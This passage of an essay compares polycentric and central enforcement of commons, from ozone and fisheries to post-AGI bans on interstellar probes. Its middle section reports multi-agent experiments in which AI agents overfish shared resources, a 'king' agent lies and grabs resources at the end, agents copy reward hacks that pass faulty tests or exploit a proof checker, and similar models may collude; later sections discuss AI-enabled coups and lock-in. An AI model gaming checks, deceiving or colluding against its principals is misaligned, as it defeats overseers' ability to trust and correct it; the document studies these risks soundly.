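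National regulators have more power over companies. The United States now requires new satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their work, and in 2023 it fined the broadcaster Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite in the wrong orbit. An operator that dislikes such rules can seek a licence elsewhere, though losing access to American customers would be expensive.

SpaceX, the largest satellite operator, also has its own reasons to be careful. Its Starlink network has about two-thirds of all working satellites, so the company bears much of the risk it creates. In January 2026, it said it would lower about 4,400 of its satellites that year from 550 to 480 kilometres, where dead satellites fall out of orbit sooner. This is useful restraint without a central authority, but it depends on the company continuing to need low orbit.

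### Which features go with success

| Case | Main actors | Who monitors | Sanction | Outcome so far | Can errors be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Nearly all states, few producers | Scientists, members' reports | Trade ban on outsiders, help or trade limits for violators | Near-complete phase-out | Mostly, over decades |
| Climate | All states, many firms | Scientists, governments | None for missing a target | Lower projected warming, higher emissions | Largely not, for a thousand years or more |
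| Mackerel | Six coastal parties and Russia | ICES, governments | Limits and port bans for Russia, pressure from buyers | Years of overfishing, some recent improvement | Usually, if the stock does not collapse |
| Seabed | The authority's members, the United States | The authority, national agencies | Weak against non-members | No agreed mining rules, a rival American route | No |
| Antarctica | 29 countries with a vote | Members inspect one another | Protest | Ban intact | No |
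| Orbit | A few space powers and large firms | Radars, operators | Small national fines, none for states | Debris growing | In low orbits only |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of features that occur together, but they rule out some simple explanations. A small number of actors is not enough to secure cooperation, because seven parties failed to share mackerel. Monitoring is not enough either, since mackerel and large orbital debris are among the most closely watched resources in the world.

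The record fits better with the idea that agreements succeed when restraint requires little sacrifice. The two clear successes, ozone and Antarctica, required the leading powers to give up little compared with what they expected to gain or preserve. Agreeing on who bears the burden also seems to help, as it did with the ozone fund and Barents Sea cod. The ozone treaty also had a penalty that its members profited from imposing. None of the other five cases has one, although the Russian mackerel cap comes close, because Russia's competitors can catch the fish it leaves in the sea.

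A post-AGI agreement might copy the ozone treaty's trade ban by denying outsiders chips, cloud services or access to markets. This could work well against an actor that still depends on those things, but the ozone treaty needed time. The last country joined 22 years after governments adopted it, and latecomers could keep using the chemicals until they joined. The ozone layer could withstand those emissions. If any one latecomer had been able to destroy the layer in an afternoon, the treaty would have had to work before any country ratified it.

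## How AI agents behave when they share a commons

People negotiated the ozone and mackerel agreements. After AGI, AI systems may do much of the negotiating or advise the people who do it, and Ostrom's findings may not apply to them. The irrigators she studied remembered who had cheated, cared about their reputations and expected to live beside the same neighbours for decades. An AI agent may not remember its previous dealings, and its owner can replace it or run a thousand copies. Researchers have begun to test such agents in simulated commons.

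### Twelve months at a simulated lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what the others took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

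If each of the five agents takes 10 tons of fish in the first month, the 50 tons left double to 100. If one agent takes 30 tons instead, only 30 remain, and they double to 60. If all five then take 10, the stock falls to 10 tons and recovers to 20. If they take those 20 tons the next month, at 4 tons each, the greedy agent ends up with 44 tons and the others with 24 each. Each could have caught 120 tons over the year by taking 10 every month. Even after the first month's overfishing, the group could have restored the stock to 100 tons by catching only 2 tons each in the second month.

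Most of the fifteen models did badly. Several emptied the resource in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53 percent of runs, but in only 33 percent when a selfish newcomer joined after three months. Letting the agents talk to each other helped, as it does with people in the laboratory. Reminding them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount lengthened the average run by four months.

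Newer models usually manage a commons among equals, but most still fail when one agent has more power than the others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of money that doubled after each round. In some games one agent was a "boss", who chose after seeing what the others had taken. In others it was a "king", who could also take everything left. In the last version the king could lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

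| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the improvement since GovSim comes from an easier game. The same model, GPT-4o, went from 53 percent in GovSim to a perfect record in Borah's game, which rewards agents for what they leave in the pool as well as for what they take.

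The kings' greed was mostly self-defeating. With GPT-4o-mini, the group earned about $42 under a king and $1,032 as four equals, so even a king who took all $42 would have earned less than the equals' average of $258. The same model answered every test question about sustainable extraction correctly, so ignorance doesn't explain the greed.

### Ostrom's principles as proposals and as tests

Several authors have proposed applying Ostrom's principles to AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy as five kinds of commons, and asks who belongs to each, who monitors it and who can change its rules. Its examples include data cooperatives and publicly funded supercomputers. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes using rules like Ostrom's inside companies to change AI agents' incentives so that the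 agents serve the organisation.

These are ways of classifying and designing institutions, and neither author has tested whether the principles restrain AI agents. Garrido-Merchán is also concerned mainly with sharing the resources that go into AI, which is a different problem from stopping their dangerous use. Openly published models make the first principle hard to satisfy, because nobody can draw a boundary around a file that anyone may copy.

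In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested the principle that users should take part in changing the rules. Five agents shared a lake like GovSim's, but each needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. They could write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote, and the simulation enforced the laws that passed. Rehm ran each version 40 times across eight models.

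When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds and in which no one starved rose from 52.5 percent without self-government to 75 percent with it. This is encouraging but tentative, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. When the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, enough for four agents, self-government made almost no difference, raising the share from zero to 2.5 percent.

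The agents proposed expulsion as a remedy but rarely approved it when a law's preview named the agent to be expelled. Such laws made up 17 percent of all proposals, and fewer than 2 percent of them passed. In a separate test on a single law, voters approved expulsion 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would only happen later. Two-thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most of them understood that the law would expel someone.

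Adding a shared reserve of 100 units to self-government raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, and all five agents survived in ten of the 40 runs. This fits the evidence from threshold games that restraint is easier when it leaves everyone with enough. Giving the agents more time to reason produced the same success rate, but every success involved expelling members.

### Free riders and sanctions

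*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would pay to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into their group's fund. The fund grew by 60 percent before the group's members divided it equally. If all seven share one fund, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its giver, so each agent does best by giving nothing. In the group with sanctions, members could spend a token to give another member one token or to take away three.

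Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people had in the original human experiment. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less. Of these, o1-mini contributed the least, giving 5.4 tokens on average and a quarter of its endowment or less in 69 percent of its decisions. To enforce cooperation, human players punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse.

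The evidence that reasoning makes AI selfish is weak. One version of the reasoning model o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, and two of the five reasoning models or settings had only one run. The later paper *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Four Anthropic models cooperated about 70 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 to 6.3 percent for two small OpenAI models.

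*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models all defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they used reasoning. It compared four remedies: repeating the game, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting players delegate their choice to a trusted mediator, and allowing binding contracts. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition led to much less cooperation when an agent faced different kinds of partner.

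This ranking raises a problem for polycentric governance without a central authority, because Ostrom's villages relied heavily on repetition and reputation. The contracts in the experiment changed the players' payoffs directly, so nobody could refuse to pay, which makes them more like the court judgment in West Basin than a promise between rivals.

### How cheating spreads

Cheating can also spread from one agent to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with design and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test demanded a wrong answer, so honest code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

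Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams where agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, 94 percent of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection against copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

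Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12 percent. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents warned about a cheat in a team experiment, 20 percent cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record marked it as accepted.

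These results do not show that AI agents in general are easily corrupted. About 80 percent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. The habit of cheating also faded quickly in some settings, and in the networks no agent cheated on the next problem.

Something similar has happened without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were proving mathematical theorems when one found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents found the trick. According to the technology site tbreak, the group got fake proofs of the last 34 problems accepted in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, which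 in Ostrom's terms is monitoring, but they had no way to impose sanctions.

It is less clear how much of the cheating in such cases comes from imitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that, in another group, the agents that found the messages about cheating were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Local commons depend on people learning from violations. When a farmer in Castellón was fined, the others learned that the guards were watching, but they learned nothing new about how to steal water. In Vaid's experiments, agents also learned a working method from a rejected cheat. Actors could likewise learn a method from someone else's attempt at an irreversible action. Suppose ten actors can take such an action, one tries, and the others stop it. If each of the other nine then copied the attempt with a probability of 34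 percent, and monitors stopped 90 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27 percent. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 34 percent comes from coding agents with little to lose.

One response would be to announce that somebody broke the rule but keep the method secret. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the accusation is true, a drawback that METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions showed.

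### Copies of one model

The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirms that all five agents in a GovSim run use the same model. The four agents in Borah's games also share a model. Such a "society" may therefore just repeat one model's habits. But real AI agents might also be copies, so it matters whether copies trust one another more easily.

In the standard prisoners' dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose both expect to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If the other player is similar enough to make the same switch with probability *b*, cooperating is worth 2*b* on average, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection when *b* is above one half. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's, but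 it is much more natural for two copies of a program than for two strangers.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar each was to the other player. Six of them always defected at 0 percent similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Similarity increased cooperation much less when there were more than two players.

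It would be risky to rely on agents cooperating because they are similar. Some models cooperated even when the similarity score came from random coin tosses, so a rival could exploit them with a false score. Two governments that use the same model would also give it different instructions, so their agents would no longer be the same. Kundu and colleagues add that similar agents might collude against the people they work for.

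Copies of one model also break the assumption that actors fail independently. Ten authorities advised by the same model may all make the same mistake, and a monitor running on that model may miss it. This is a serious concern, but copies do not always share a weakness. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats even though it ran on the same model as the agents that copied the cheats.

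### Assigned roles and known endings

Agents in these experiments may be acting out a role more than responding to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which models' contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing. In Rehm's simulation, when the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own expulsion 91 percent of the time when given a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5 percent of the time when given one about self-interest. A post-AGI actor's behaviour might depend just as heavily on its owner's instructions, which rivals might never see.

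The games are also very short compared with a long reflection, and agents' behaviour can change as history accumulates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 percent of prisoners' dilemmas when it could see one past round, but in 25 percent when it could see eighty. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in both conditions.

Some of Borah's games ended in a more worrying way. The agents knew how many rounds remained. In the games with a king that GPT-4o and o3 sustained to the end, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the twelfth and last, when it no longer needed the pool to recover. Its earlier restraint had given the other agents very little evidence of how it would act in the final round.

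## Polycentric and central enforcement compared for irreversible actions after AGI

The kings in Borah's games took the most when the game was about to end and nobody could respond. After AGI, an actor might be able to choose when to take an action that leaves everyone else unable to respond. Writers on the long-term future have mainly discussed three such actions: sending self-replicating probes to the stars, releasing a technology that lets a few people destroy many, and locking in a set of values or institutions.

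### Probes, black balls and lock-in

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a race to settle the stars. A probe, which he calls a seed, lands at an unclaimed star, builds up resources and launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the star, because property rights seem hard to enforce against ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Colonists who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those who care mainly about staying there. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks.

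This result depends on many generations of settlers and little coordination among them. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that crossed long distances in one journey would have few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

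In two of the cases Hanson analyses with the 1998 model, ambitious colonists should also wait to launch until growth at home has slowed. Waiting would help a long reflection, but a power that feared a rival's launch might still go early.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban physics research or confiscate glass, but the knowledge would spread anyway, and nobody can un-invent a technology.

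Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Human dictatorships usually weaken when the dictator dies or the successors disagree. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could avoid these problems. It could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and check them against one another for errors. If the world's dominant powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. A central authority created to prevent irreversible actions could therefore lock in its own goals irreversibly.

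### Bostrom's case for global governance

Bostrom starts from the hypothesis that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

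The semi-anarchic condition has three features that together allow four kinds of disaster. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives. Many are largely selfish, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

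| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | A few malicious people | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Nuclear weapons that make a first strike safe | Powerful actors with a strong incentive | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people who each do slight damage | Regulation that every state adopts |
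| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Careful people who misjudge the risk | Caution by everyone who has the technology |

Bostrom then considers ways to prevent these disasters without stronger enforcement. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, and that slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is worthwhile but would mostly delay the disasters.

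Reducing the number of malicious people would help little, because nobody knows how many it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to a million. Halving the number of malicious people covers only 0.3 of that scale's six factors of ten, so it would prevent disaster in about 5 percent of cases. Bostrom considers a 5 or 10 percent reduction in this kind of risk plausible.

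That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom's best-known illustration of policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. This has little to do with restraining post-AGI actors, who mostly belong to type 2a. Watching citizens does not stop their government from attacking, and Bostrom notes that strong control at home may even have made wars between states worse. He gives the race to build superintelligence as a real example of type 2a, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take more risk.

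The remaining premise is that states will not solve such problems by voluntary agreement. Bostrom's main evidence is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted the risk of annihilation. Getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiations can also take decades, and a new danger might emerge with only days of warning.

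This is a strong argument for arranging to deal with a danger before it appears, but a weaker one for a central authority, because powerful states could also agree in advance on joint enforcement. Bostrom accepts several forms of global governance, including strong multilateral institutions and a single dominant superpower. He thinks a vulnerable world needs the ability to stop the worst actions reliably, whoever has it.

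### The dangers of a single authority

Bostrom warns that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to express unusual opinions. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Bostrom does not claim that the benefits of stronger governance outweigh its costs.

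Bostrom's earlier paper on singletons explains why recovery would be hard. A bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, and its people would have nowhere else to go. It might use surveillance and mind-control technology to prevent rebellion permanently. A good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping different societies within it, although a bad one could abolish them.

AI could also make it easier for a few people to seize such an authority from within. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought note that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that need. Every government faces this risk, but a coup inside a world authority would leave no outside power to oppose it.

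Establishing a single authority could be dangerous too. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that if rivals expected one project to take over the world, they might attack it first, even if the consequences were catastrophic. It also argues that concentrating power in one organisation attracts ruthless people to the top. It claims that centralised rule has historically been associated with totalitarianism and genocide, but this is weaker evidence because no government has ever ruled the world and many centralised states are not totalitarian.

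Bostrom suggests dividing control of a surveillance system so that several independent parties have to approve its use. Abuse would then be unlikely as long as the parties decided independently. This safeguard puts a polycentric arrangement inside a central one. It would fail if one faction chose all the parties, or if whoever controlled the soldiers could ignore the parties' decisions.

### Mistakes by people who mean well

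The dangers discussed so far come from actors who want power or expect to benefit from a harmful act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group can make the same sort of mistake even when everyone in it wants only the common good.

In one example, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead. Whether the planet is cooled therefore depends on the most optimistic of the twenty estimates, even if the average estimate was correct. In a real case, Thomas Austin imported a few rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, but only one had to think the rabbits would do little harm.

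Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so nobody should take it. Each actor estimates its value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the action is good. If *p* is that chance and *N* actors decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Actors able to act alone | Chance that somebody takes the harmful action |
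|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Building ten AI systems that all care about humanity would therefore not be enough to prevent an irreversible mistake, and neither would checking that none of the ten governments in charge of them has bad intentions.

Actors can reduce this problem without a central authority by requiring stronger evidence before they act alone. In one version of the model, four actors get the best results if each acts only when it estimates the value at 1 or more. This reduces the chance that somebody takes the harmful action from 50 percent to 9 percent. It also raises the chance that all four pass up an action with a true value of +1 from 0.06 percent to about 6 percent. That seems a small drawback when the harmful mistake is irreversible and the good action can wait.

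Rules that require unanimous approval have the opposite problem. If ten actors can each veto an action worth +1, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one will wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and mention UN Security Council vetoes as a possible example.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a good reason not to require permission for ordinary inventions, but it is less convincing for actions that could end civilisation, because people can only learn from a past they survived. The curse is also an argument for making such decisions jointly, which independent powers could do as well as a world government.

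### Arguments for keeping several powers

Some recent writers favour polycentric governance for reasons that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would converge on one set of values even if they reasoned well and had all the facts, so they recommend that AI systems follow the norms of the community they serve, with several overlapping authorities setting the rules. This approach suits questions on which communities can reasonably differ, such as how an AI should talk about religion. It does not work for an action that affects every community at once, because a community that forbids the action gains nothing if its neighbour allows it.

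*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI could help independent parties cooperate. Personal AI agents could find deals, negotiate them and monitor compliance with little effort. Programs that can read each other's code might also verify in advance how the other will respond, and so cooperate where people would be too uncertain to try. This could be very useful for treaties, but a government would have to prove that the program it showed its rivals was the one it used, and that it had no other system ready to take over.

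In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. A single foreign country might be allowed to own up to 20 percent of a company. Rivals who share in the profits and votes would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project. Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one leading company or several, but notes that competition makes restraint harder, because if one company declines to develop a harmful product, another may develop it.

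This plan spreads ownership more widely than enforcement. The government of the country where a company is based could stop it from developing or selling a dangerous system, but foreign shareholders could not easily stop that government. As a last resort, other countries could seize data centres on their own territory. Bostrom also mentions a switch that would disable critical AI hardware if enough of its keyholders agreed. This is closer to the joint enforcement that a long reflection would need.

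### A treaty on interstellar probes

Suppose ten post-AGI powers agree that nobody will send self-replicating probes out of the solar system until the long reflection is over. They would first have to define which preparations count as violations. These might include testing a machine that can build copies of itself from asteroid material, and building a launcher that can accelerate an object beyond 1,000 kilometres a second. A probe at that speed would take about 1,300 years to reach the nearest star, which would give the other powers time to send something faster after it.

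Launching large probes would be hard to hide because it takes so much energy. Accelerating one tonne to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 125 terawatt-hours even at perfect efficiency, roughly as much electricity as the world now uses in a day and a half. But a one-gram probe would need a millionth of that, about as much as a dozen American homes use in a year. If probes that small could replicate, monitors would have to look for the probes and their factories as well as the launcher.

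Scientific missions would need licences. Suppose five independent bodies review each application, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous launch and the same chance of wrongly refusing a safe one.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous launches approved | Safe launches refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |
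| A single body decides | 16% | 16% |

Five bodies deciding by majority make far fewer wrong approvals and wrong refusals than a single body. For irreversible launches, requiring all five to approve may be best, because a wrongly refused mission can be proposed again. But repeated applications give a dangerous project more chances of approval, so the five would have to treat a new application as a review of the old one unless the design had changed. The advantage disappears if all five rely on the same AI model or the same faulty data. A central authority could get the same benefit by setting up five independent panels.

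Each power would station inspectors at its rivals' launchers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile factories. The powers would also build a shared switch into each launcher's power supply, so that the other nine could shut it down. They would have to decide how many of the nine must agree to a shutdown. Suppose each of the nine has a 60 percent chance of using the switch in a real emergency, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly wanting to use it in any given year.

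If any one of the nine could shut down the launcher, they would almost always stop a real emergency, but there would be a 37 percent chance of a wrongful shutdown each year. Requiring three of the nine to agree would give a 97 percent chance of stopping a real emergency and a 0.8 percent yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown. If all nine had to agree, they would stop a real emergency only 1 percent of the time, even though most members were willing to act.

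The other parties would agree in advance to destroy the launcher together if its owner disabled the switch. The treaty should specify what evidence justifies an attack, who takes part and how the owner can still back down, because arguing over these questions during a crisis would give the owner time to launch.

### Who can stop the last step

Once probes have left, catching them may be impossible. If a probe travels at 10 percent of the speed of light, an interceptor travelling at 11 percent needs ten days to catch it if it leaves a day later, and ten years if it leaves a year later. An interceptor can never catch a probe that left earlier and travels at least as fast. The interceptors would also need launchers as powerful as the ones the treaty restricts, so their operator would have most of what it needed to break the treaty.

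A violator could also send many probes. If the others had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 1,000 probes, they would have only a 0.004 percent chance of destroying them all, and one survivor might be enough to start replicating. Hanson's model suggests that better shielding could greatly reduce the number needed, since a million probes that are twice as penetrating would be as effective as a trillion ordinary ones. Completing the launcher is therefore the last step that others can reliably stop.

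At that point, the outcome depends on whether the other powers are strong enough to destroy it. Suppose the violator has 20 percent of all military power, two-thirds of the rest, measured by strength, is willing to fight, and those willing to fight need a 1.5-to-1 advantage. They have about 53 percent and need 30 percent, so they can stop the violator. If the violator had more than about 31 percent, they could not.

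A safe margin might not last long. If the violator's power doubled every year while everyone else's doubled every two years, it would pass that limit in about twenty months and match all the others combined after four years. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Davidson argues that a leading country might do this after AGI through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The other powers would then have to limit the leader's growth, share its technology or accept that they could no longer enforce the treaty against it. Any limit on growth would be far more intrusive than a ban on probes and harder to agree on, because the leader would give up wealth before it had done anything wrong.

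A nuclear power might also respond to the destruction of its launcher with a nuclear strike, and the other powers might prefer to let it launch its probes. An enforcement plan would be credible only if the powers cared enough about the unclaimed stars to risk a war over them. People who expected the probes to have no effect on Earth for thousands of years might not care that much. A world government would avoid this problem if it had already disarmed its members, but disarming a nuclear power against its will would carry the same risk.

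### When a treaty becomes a singleton

If the ten powers could always stop a launch, their treaty might seem to be a singleton. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation.

A treaty that only banned probes would determine whether anyone could claim other stars, but each member would keep its own taxes, laws and borders. However, a treaty that always worked would need much of a singleton's power to prevent threats, because its members would have to stop any country or alliance from becoming strong enough to break it. As the example of unequal growth shows, they might end up regulating armies, factories and AI research to enforce the ban.

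Bostrom adds that a singleton may contain many independent agents with different goals. He counts a universal moral code as a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to make world society act in a coordinated, goal-oriented way. A single prohibition is probably not prescriptive enough, since the ten powers could obey it while disagreeing about everything else. A treaty under which a council could add new prohibitions and always enforce them would come much closer to being a singleton.

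The treaty could also count as a singleton without being a central authority. If ten armies always acted together against a violator, the world would have a single effective decision about launches, but no one body would command all the force. A council that tried to misuse the treaty would therefore need several armies to follow its orders, rather than just one as the leader of a world army would. This safeguard would disappear if the members merged their armies or came to depend on one AI system to run them.

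### Comparing the errors

Polycentric and central enforcement can each fail in four main ways: by missing a violation, prohibiting something harmless, abusing power, or being unable to correct a mistake.

| | Central authority | Polycentric treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | Responds quickly, but one inspectorate may have blind spots | Several inspectorates may notice more, but members may hesitate or be too weak to act |
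| False prohibitions | One bad ruling binds everyone | A high approval threshold blocks more harmless projects |
| Abuse | A captured authority controls everyone | Strong members may exempt themselves or collude |
| Repair after error | Quick if the leaders want change, perhaps impossible if they don't | Members can compare policies, but amending the treaty may take years |

Missed violations and abuse matter most, because either can be permanent. The choice between the two arrangements therefore depends heavily on whether a central authority would prevent more irreversible actions than it risked taking itself. Suppose *n* powers each try to take an irreversible action with a small yearly probability *q*. A treaty stops a fraction *t* of these attempts and a central authority stops a larger fraction *c*. If the authority's yearly chance of permanent capture is *k*, it is safer than the treaty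 when

*k* < *nq*(*c* − *t*).

If ten powers each have a 1 percent chance per year of attempting an irreversible action, and the treaty stops 90 percent of attempts while the authority stops 99 percent, the authority is safer if its yearly risk of capture is below 0.9 percent. If that risk is 0.5 percent, the chance of a century without disaster is about 55 percent under the authority and 37 percent under the treaty. If the risk is 2 percent, the chance under the authority falls to 12 percent. If each power attempts an irreversible action only once in a thousand years on average, the authority is safer than the treaty only if its yearly risk of capture is below 0.09 percent.

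Nobody knows these numbers, and the model leaves out the risks of a war to create the authority and of collusion among the treaty's members. It also assumes that every capture is as bad as a successful defection. Still, it shows why reasonable people can disagree about the same dangers. Those who expect frequent attempts that only overwhelming force can stop will favour a central authority, while those who think attempts are rare, or that a treaty would stop nearly all of them, will worry more about who would control that authority.

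In every version of this example, the chance of disaster is far too high for a period of reflection that might last thousands of years. Either arrangement would have to become much safer over time, for example through defences that make irreversible actions harder, rather than catching the same share of attempts forever.

### The patchwork of AI law in 2026

Governments already regulate AI through separate, overlapping laws. California requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 gives developers 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the most capable models, China has different rules, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

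The patchwork is evidence that several governments can regulate the same companies without a world regulator. These governments also learn from one another. New York, for example, modelled much of the final version of its law on California's. But these laws apply to companies that courts can fine, and none lets California or the European Union stop a national government from using AI for an irreversible action.
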